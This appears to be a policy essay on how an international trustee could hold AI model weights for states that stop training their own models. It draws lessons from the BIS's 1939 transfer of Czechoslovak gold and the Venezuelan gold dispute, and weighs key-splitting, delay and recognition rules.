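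*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares a threshold scheme with escrow by a state authority as ways to hold the identity of the person behind an AI agent, rather than AI weights. It concedes that the threshold scheme resists abuse better, and it advises against escrow where nobody can show that courts restrain the authority in charge. A trustee with the BIS's immunities might struggle to show this, although the BIS's customers can sue it over banking transactions.

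A threshold also changes what happens when people do nothing. The gold moved in 1939 because nobody stopped Beyen, but under a 3-of-5 rule it would have stayed where it was unless three holders acted. This helps when an occupier is trying to extract weights, but it hurts a state whose access the developer has just cut off, since that beneficiary also needs three holders to act. The agreement could address this by obliging the holders to release the weights once independent monitors confirmed that the developer's service had been down for, say, 30 days. The suspension of June 2026 was shorter than that, so it would not have triggered a release.

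### Does the lesson of the gold still apply?

The main lesson of 1939 is that a custodian should be able to question and delay an order that looks valid, because the custodian may be the last party able to prevent a loss. Because weights differ from gold, this advice is more important for them in some respects and less important in others.

The first difference is that weights can be copied. Germany could get the gold only if Prague lost it, whereas a developer that deposits weights still has them. Several trustees in different countries could hold the same model, and a state that wanted to deprive the beneficiary of it would have to stop all of them. Prague could have divided its gold among more custodians, but each would have held only a part. The distinction between earmarked gold and a sight account also doesn't matter for weights, because any copy with the right fingerprint is as good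 as any other. The lesson of the 1939 transfer is therefore weaker for weights, since one trustee's failure need not deprive the beneficiary of the model.

Copying makes theft harder to detect, though. An auditor can discover missing gold by counting the bars, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Copying also changes what a stronger state would demand. Germany wanted Prague's gold for itself, whereas a developer's government already has the weights, so it would more likely tell the trustee to delete its copy or ignore the beneficiary's request.

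Unlike gold, weights also become outdated. The gold that Czechoslovakia recovered in 1982 was worth far more than it had been in 1948. For AI models, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer would need about an eighth as much computing power to match the deposited model, and the best new models would probably be well ahead of it. Waiting until the next Board meeting in 1939 would not have hurt Prague. A beneficiary of AI weights would lose some value by waiting a few weeks, and a delay of several years might make the deposit almost worthless. The lesson is weaker here too, because a trustee of weights can do serious harm just by being slow.

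Because weights age, the depositor could also quietly break its promise by no longer depositing new models, without ordering or pressuring the trustee to do anything. The trustee would still have the old weights, but they would lose value every month. Normally a determined country can build last year's model for itself, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but a country that had agreed not to train large models could not.

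A halt to training would slow the ageing of deposited weights. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training above the limit and restrict research into better algorithms, so a deposited model could stay close to the best available for years. Weight escrow would therefore work much better under a shared halt than if one country stopped while another kept training, though the country that stopped alone would need more protection.

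Third, weights are useless without computing power, whereas Prague could have spent its gold wherever there was a buyer. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A state that wanted to cut off a beneficiary could block the beneficiary's supply of chips without putting any pressure on the trustee. This again weakens the lesson from the gold transfer, because even a trustee that resisted every improper order might not be able to preserve access.

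Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computing capacity for a government's sensitive work and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many countries could afford that, but they would have to buy the chips before a crisis and replace them as they became outdated. A good agreement would treat the chips as part of the deposit. The need for chips also gives some protection against theft, since a small criminal group might be unable to run a stolen frontier model, but it would do little to stop a major power.

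Questioning an order is much more important when the asset is AI weights, because they are more dangerous than gold. Whoever holds weights can use them repeatedly, whereas the Reichsbank could spend each bar of Prague's gold only once. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded in six or seven out of ten, and these are the models a beneficiary would most want.

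A trustee of weights would therefore sometimes have good reason to refuse even an order that a beneficiary gave freely, and Beyen's defence that he had a duty to obey would be much less convincing. But the developer's government could use the danger as an excuse whenever it wanted to stop a release. Anthropic said the letter of June 2026 cited national security without giving details. The trustee would need to decide in advance how much evidence to demand and who could examine secret evidence.

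Weights differ most from gold when a mistaken transfer has to be undone. The Tripartite Commission could repay Czechoslovakia with different bars, because one kilogram of pure gold can replace another. Once a state has copied a model's weights, no payment or replacement can take away its ability to run the model. Contracts also help little once weights are in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open models, which users allegedly put to military use although the licence forbade it. If an occupier forced a beneficiary to request unencrypted weights and the trustee sent them, the trustee could never get them back.

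A wrongful refusal is easier to correct, as long as somebody corrects it soon. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its order. A trustee that is unsure about a request for plain weights should therefore usually wait, but only for a short, fixed time. Meanwhile, it could let the beneficiary use the model on controlled chips or through the trustee's own computers, so that the beneficiary doesn't lose access during the delay.

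## Would a trustee built like the BIS stay neutral toward the states it serves?

A trustee modelled on the BIS would probably stay neutral in the sense of carrying out every correctly signed order, until its strongest members wanted something else. Whether that is good enough for a state that has given up training its own AI depends on what the state means by neutral. The word has at least three meanings here:

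- *Obedience.* The trustee carries out every valid instruction and does not judge the reasons for it.
- *Equal treatment.* The trustee applies the same rules to every member, strong or weak.
- *Loyalty to the beneficiary.* The trustee protects the state for which it holds the asset against the depositor, against other members and, if necessary, against people who sign in that state's name. It is neutral if it would do the same for any other beneficiary.

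In March 1939 the BIS was neutral in the sense that it followed its customers' orders. It was not loyal to Prague, and as a banker it had no duty to be. On paper it also treated its members equally, since Beyen would presumably have carried out the same kind of order for any customer. But a rule that every order takes effect at once favors invaders over the countries they invade, even if the bank applies it to everyone.

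During the war the BIS also stopped treating states equally. It blocked Norway's dividend but paid the Netherlands' through the Reichsbank. The BIS's introductory note says it paid Finland's for 1941–42 this way too, although Germany had not occupied Finland. Norway may have been better off with a blocked dividend than the Dutch were with one in German hands, so unequal treatment can sometimes serve a beneficiary better.

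The three meanings also lead to different answers in the situations that a trustee of AI weights would most need to plan for:

| Situation | Obedience | Equal treatment | Loyalty to the beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An occupied state's ministry signs away its access | Carry out the order | Do what the trustee would do for any member | Refuse, and keep the access for the state |
| Two governments claim the same access | No answer, because two signed orders conflict | Apply one test to every such dispute | Serve whichever government really represents the country |
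| A strong state wants a beneficiary cut off | Depends on who may give orders | Refuse, unless the grounds would apply to any member | Refuse, unless the beneficiary has broken the agreement |

### An occupied beneficiary

Suppose a small state has stopped training AI models, and a trustee gives its technology ministry access to a foreign one. A neighbour then occupies the capital. Three days later, the ministry sends the trustee a genuine, signed order to reassign its access to a research institute in the neighbour's country.

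Under the BIS's 1939 practice, the president could approve this alone over a weekend and tell the ministry afterwards. If the occupier then wanted to move its new access to a data centre that other governments could not reach, the trustee might well help, just as the BIS found gold for the Reichsbank in Amsterdam and Brussels.

Under the BIS's present Statutes, two employees could still carry out the order without asking the Board. The order might fail if the largest members had imposed sanctions on the occupier, because the trustee would probably suspend the occupier, as the BIS suspended Russia's central bank in 2022. But that suspension took the BIS 14 days, and the institute could have been using the model for most of that time.

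Beyen could have protected Prague's gold by leaving it where it was, but a trustee that refused the order would still have to decide what to do about the ministry's existing access to the AI model. If it leaves the access on, the occupier can use the model from the ministry's own computers. If it switches the access off, hospitals and tax offices that depend on the model may stop working, and the state loses what it was promised. If it moves the access to a government in exile, it has to decide whether the exiles represent the country.

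The state could partly solve this by naming essential civilian users in peacetime. The trustee could run the model on its own computers, keep serving those users and block everyone else. The occupier would also control the hospitals, but it would get much less from a model that answered only a hospital's ordinary requests.

### Two governments, one entitlement

The long dispute over Venezuela's gold is a useful precedent for a trustee with two claimants. The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes for Venezuela's central bank directly, not through the BIS.

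In January 2019 Venezuela's National Assembly announced that President Nicolás Maduro had usurped his office and that its own president, Juan Guaidó, was interim president. Britain recognised Guaidó on 4 February. In July he appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad, while Maduro's appointee still ran the bank in Caracas. Venezuela's highest court declared Guaidó's board void, but his side said the court was corrupt and served Maduro. The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) sets out this history because the judges had to decide which board could give orders about the gold.

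The Bank had already refused in 2018 to let Caracas withdraw part of the gold, citing money-laundering rules, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts*. In May 2020 the Maduro board sued it for breaking its contract to accept the board's instructions. Five days later the Bank, which had received conflicting orders, used a procedure in English law to ask the court whose orders to follow. A year earlier, Deutsche Bank had gone to court over about $120 million it owed the same central bank, and paid the money to court-appointed receivers.

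The Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that judges must accept the British government's word on who is a foreign head of state, a rule lawyers call the "one voice" principle. The Court saw no need to look beyond the government's statement, even though Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's envoy, and Guaidó's board conceded that Maduro had at least some control of the country. It asked a lower court to decide whether the Venezuelan rulings against Guaidó's board should have any effect in England. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, it added that those rulings could have no effect to the extent that they depended on Guaidó not being president.

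A lower-court judge then refused to give effect to the Venezuelan rulings, and the Court of Appeal took up the dispute in *Deutsche Bank AG* (2023). The opposition's assembly had dissolved Guaidó's interim government in January 2023, before the appeal judges ruled, and Britain then recognised neither man as president. The court decided that what Guaidó had done while Britain recognised him still counted as the acts of a foreign state, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*. The assembly had also expressly preserved the central bank board he had appointed, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*. So the board still had a claim to the gold, although Guaidó's office no longer existed and the board had never run the bank in Caracas.

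US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Two earthquakes struck Venezuela in June, and within days MPs in London tabled a motion on releasing the country's gold, which 30 of them signed (UK Parliament's *Release of Venezuela's gold reserves held at the Bank of England* (2026)). In August Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition agreed to seek the gold together to pay for reconstruction (Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026)). In September Britain and Venezuela announced that they would exchange ambassadors again (Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono y exige al Banco de Inglaterra devolver* (2026)). The Bank of England still had the gold in late November, when Venezuela's ruling party announced that a British official would soon visit Caracas to discuss it (Diario Libre's *Venezuela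 recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los "próximos días"* (2026)).

The Bank of England did better than the BIS of 1939 in that, when it doubted an order, it kept Venezuela's gold and asked someone else to decide. But that decision depended on the British government, so the gold's location largely determined who could speak for Venezuela. A state that relied on a trustee in London would in effect let the Foreign Office choose its representative in any such dispute.

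The long freeze also did less harm to the gold than it would have done to AI weights. The court valued the gold at about $1.95 billion, and by August 2026 it was worth an estimated $4 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026). By November 2026, six and a half years had passed since the lawsuit of May 2020. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a model deposited at the start would be obsolete by then, because a developer could match it with less than a five-hundredth of the original computing power.

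The BIS's wartime treatment of the Baltic and Polish central banks suited the governments around it, and there is no sign that it applied a general rule. In such a dispute, the General Manager would have two signed orders and, unless the Board had written a rule, would probably freeze the account. He could not simply copy the British solution, because English judges defer to their own government and an international bank has no government to defer to.

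### A demand to cut a beneficiary off

The 1939 practice would protect a beneficiary better in this case than in the other two, provided that the agreement let only the beneficiary give orders about its own access. A demand from another government would then not count as a customer's order. The doctrine of non-interference that led to Prague losing its gold, backed by the bank's immunity, would therefore help a state whose model a stronger country wanted to switch off.

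A trust arrangement modeled on the BIS would fail if the trustee treated the developer who deposited the weights as its customer. The developer could then validly order the trustee to return or delete the weights, and an obedient trustee would comply. The arrangement might also fail in a war. Britain stopped respecting the BIS's immunity almost as soon as it declared war on Germany.

The BIS's present practice is more dangerous for the beneficiary. A trustee that followed sanctions, as the BIS said it did in 2022, would cut off any state that its main members agreed to punish. A country that used a model to attack its neighbours' power grids should lose access to it. But the United States and its allies could also impose sanctions over trade or a disputed election, and the beneficiary would have no models of its own to fall back on.

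So the change in the BIS's conduct between 1939 and 2022 makes a trustee more likely to stop an occupier whom the great powers oppose, but also less likely to defend a state that they want to punish.

Pressure can also be less visible than sanctions. Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say* relayed claims that the Bank had withheld the gold after a request from the United States. The Bank declined to comment, citing customer confidentiality. John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, later wrote in his memoirs that the British Foreign Office had agreed to block the transfer at Washington's request, according to Antena 3's *Capturarea lui Maduro ridică o întrebare de miliarde de dolari*, which relays a report in The Guardian. In January 2026 an MP asked when the Foreign Office had last discussed the gold with American officials.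 A minister replied that there was no record of any such discussions (Parallel Parliament's *Venezuela* (2026)).

These accounts can't both be complete, unless the conversation took place and nobody recorded it. Bolton was in a position to know, though he had an interest in showing that his campaign against Maduro had worked. The minister's answer covers only what is in the files. Venezuela could not find out, which matters for a designer. A custodian can give one reason for refusing an order while acting on another, and the confidentiality meant to protect the customer makes this hard to detect.

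Recognition can serve the same purpose. When the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, explained in January 2026 why Britain would not recognise the new leadership in Caracas, she told MPs that "it is important that we have the pressure in place" for a transition to democracy (City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*). She added that the Bank made its own decisions. Her aim may have been good, but a government that wants a beneficiary cut off may be able to achieve this without openly demanding it, by ceasing to recognise the people who sign the beneficiary's orders.

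### Is a central bank a good model?

The argument for a trustee like the BIS rests on four claims about central banks: they have experience as custodians, treaties can give them immunity, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their members care about their reputation.

Central bankers have real experience as custodians. The Bank of England stores about 400,000 gold bars for governments and institutions around the world, according to the report that Antena 3 relays. But guarding gold is poor training for protecting a computer file from hackers. Central bankers are also used to executing orders quickly, which was part of the problem in 1939. Supporters could reply that a trustee can hire security engineers, and that it would borrow central banking's careful records of who owns what. This is a fair reply about security, but it doesn't address the habit of quick obedience, which only a rule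 can change.

Immunity keeps a host government from seizing the deposit, but in the Czechoslovak case it also kept Britain from stopping a coerced order. The founders of a trustee could adopt a narrower immunity, which would let a court or tribunal suspend a transfer for a few weeks but forbid anyone to redirect or take the deposit. This seems a clear improvement on the treaties of 1930, as long as the host government obeys the rule in a crisis.

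The claim about repeated dealings comes from a standard argument in game theory. A member that gains from an arrangement every year will not cheat if it would lose more in future gains than it would get by cheating. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a state, and it values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, starting with 9 for next year. If it expects the arrangement to last indefinitely, expulsion would lose it 90, so it would cheat only for a prize worth more than 90. If it thinks the arrangement will matter for only three more years, it would lose about 24.

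The figures are invented, but they show why the argument suits gold better than AI. A state that expects AI to transform its power within a few years has much to gain from betrayal and less reason to value later cooperation. The state it betrays also cannot retaliate if it has given up its own models. Supporters could answer that other members would see the betrayal and stop cooperating. That might deter a state that depends on those members for chips, minerals or markets, and it is probably the best defence of this part of the argument.

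Members would want the trustee to have a good reputation, since nobody would rely on a body that betrayed its customers. But a bank's reputation can survive a betrayal if its most important customers were not the victims. The BIS outlived both the scandal over Prague's gold and the call for its abolition. Small customers can still put pressure on a custodian by withdrawing their assets, and more countries have been trying to bring their reserves home, according to the report that Antena 3 relays.

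A beneficiary of weights could make the same threat only if it had something to take with it. For example, it might hold an encrypted copy of the model at home, with a right to the key if an independent panel found that the trustee had broken the agreement. The beneficiary would then have a much better reason to trust the trustee, but the developer would have a reason not to deposit its best model.

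Record-keeping is therefore the strongest part of the case for the central-bank model. The case is weakest on incentives, because it gives no reason to expect a trustee to resist a strong member on behalf of a weak one.

### Five keyholders

If the key were divided among several institutions, an occupier would have to win over more than one of them. Whether that solves the problem depends on how each institution treats the order.

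Suppose that any three of five keyholders can release a model, and that a coerced but correctly signed order reaches all of them. Each obeys with probability 0.9, independently of the others. There are ten ways for exactly three holders to obey and five ways for exactly four, so the probability of a release is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The occupier gets the model 99.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if there were a single keyholder, so splitting the key makes the coerced order more likely to work. If a good rule cuts each holder's probability of obeying to 0.2, the occupier gets the model only 5.8 per cent of the time under the same scheme. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often custodians obey coerced orders.

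| Chance that each holder obeys | One holder | Any 3 of 5 | Any 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.1% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring four holders to agree does not fix a scheme whose holders nearly always obey, and it makes it harder to release a model to a state that has a right to it. A threshold exaggerates whatever the holders are already inclined to do. If each holder obeys nine genuine orders out of ten but only two coerced orders out of ten, a 3-of-5 scheme obeys 99.1 per cent of genuine orders and 5.8 per cent of coerced ones. If the holders cannot tell the two kinds of order apart, the scheme treats both in the same way. Five very suspicious holders, who each obeyed only a fifth of all orders, would refuse a rightful beneficiary 94 per cent of the time.

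The calculation also assumes that the holders decide independently, which real institutions rarely do. They might use the same rulebook, read the same news and depend on the same great power. If they always acted together, five holders would be no better than one. Suppose instead that all five act together half the time and decide separately the rest. The chance of a release then rises from 5.8 to 12.9 per cent with careful holders, who each obey 20 per cent of the time, and falls slightly, from 99.1 to 94.6 per cent, with obedient ones.

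Adding keyholders could even make each one less careful. In 1939 Beyen and Norman could each think that stopping the transfer was up to the other. A keyholder who knows two others must also agree may sign more readily than one who decides alone.

### Rules, and what they cost

A *duress clause* would suspend a beneficiary's orders after events that the beneficiary had listed in advance, such as the arrival of foreign troops in its capital. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the trustee receives 1,000 orders to reassign access, of which 20 are coerced. Its test catches 90 per cent of the coerced orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 18 coerced orders and 49 genuine ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged orders would be genuine. The numbers are again invented, but any test for a rare event has this problem. The clause should therefore only pause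 flagged orders, because refusing them all would mostly block genuine ones. A clause based on troop movements would also miss orders given under threat, as Prague's orders for the Sudetenland gold probably were.

Under a *compulsory delay*, every change of recipient would have to wait, so the trustee would not need to detect coercion. The delay is useful only if it lasts longer than other states need to react. A week would have been too short for the BIS to act against Russia's central bank in 2022, but three weeks would probably have been enough. Ordinary use of the model would continue during the delay. The delay would hurt a fleeing government unless, as with gold, it had registered a safe destination in peacetime. The trustee would also have to notify people outside the country, such as the state's ambassadors, when the delay began, because officials under occupation could not safely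 object.

The founders could fix a *recognition rule* in advance for cases where rival governments claim to represent the same state. The trustee could follow its host government, as English courts do, or the United Nations, or a vote of its members. Under any of these rules, it would sometimes turn away the government with the better claim, and a vote would give strong members another way to influence it. The rule also has to cover cases where no government is recognised, which was Britain's position on Venezuela from 2023.

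Venezuela's politicians found a sensible way around that gap in August 2026, when both delegations agreed to claim the gold together. They later planned to send a commission to London with three members from each side. A trustee could similarly promise to obey any order that both rivals had signed. But this would give each rival a veto, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a rival. The Venezuelan talks, for example, did not include María Corina Machado, the opposition leader and Nobel laureate.

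Another remedy is a *quorum without interested parties*, in which states with a stake in an order cannot vote on it. In October 1939 Fournier suggested that the BIS hold occasional Board meetings for neutral members only, with directors from countries at war giving their votes to someone such as a neutral vice-chairman. The British directors disliked the idea, and Niemeyer talked him out of it in November, according to the Bank of England's history. A committee of the President and two neutral directors was planned in 1941 and again in 1942, but was not formed either time.

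The BIS's two vice-chairmen in October 1939 were Belgian and Japanese. Germany invaded Belgium seven months later, and Japan entered the war in December 1941. By then the Belgian had become acting chairman by general agreement. A list of neutral members can go out of date quickly, so the trustee would need to decide who was neutral each time an order arrived.

Recusal would be an even bigger problem for a trustee of AI weights. The United States and China would have a stake in almost every important order, and a quorum without them might be unable to enforce its decision. If the beneficiary also had to leave the room, nobody there would speak for it.

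*Outside review* would let a tribunal decide whether the trustee had acted properly. The English courts gave the Bank of England a respectable reason to hold the gold, and they made their reasoning public, which the BIS never did for Prague. But review protected the custodian better than it protected the owner, who went without the gold for years. A panel for weights would need members appointed in peacetime and a deadline of perhaps ten days for issuing a temporary order. If filing a complaint automatically stopped a release, any rival could block a rightful beneficiary's access by complaining repeatedly. The panel should therefore have to approve each stop, even though it might sometimes approve one too late.

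The last remedy is a *limit on financial dependence*, but the BIS's experience shows why a simple percentage would not be enough. The bank's total resources fell from 606.5 million Swiss gold francs at the end of March 1939 to 509 million in September, according to its introductory note. If its investments in Germany were 294 million on both dates, Germany's share rose from 48 to 58 per cent without any new lending, because total resources fell. The bank would have been under a 50 per cent limit in March and over it by September.

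A trustee of weights could cap each member's contribution. If it cost $200 million a year to run and no state could pay more than a tenth, it would need at least ten paying members. An endowment would make it more independent, but would have to be $5 billion if the trustee spent 4 per cent of it a year, and the countries best able to provide that much are the ones the trustee might have to refuse. A trustee short of money might also offer a small state an older model or less computing time.

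Money is also easier for a trustee to secure than working hardware. Even a trustee that bought its own chips before a crisis would still need spare parts and software updates from the chips' suppliers.
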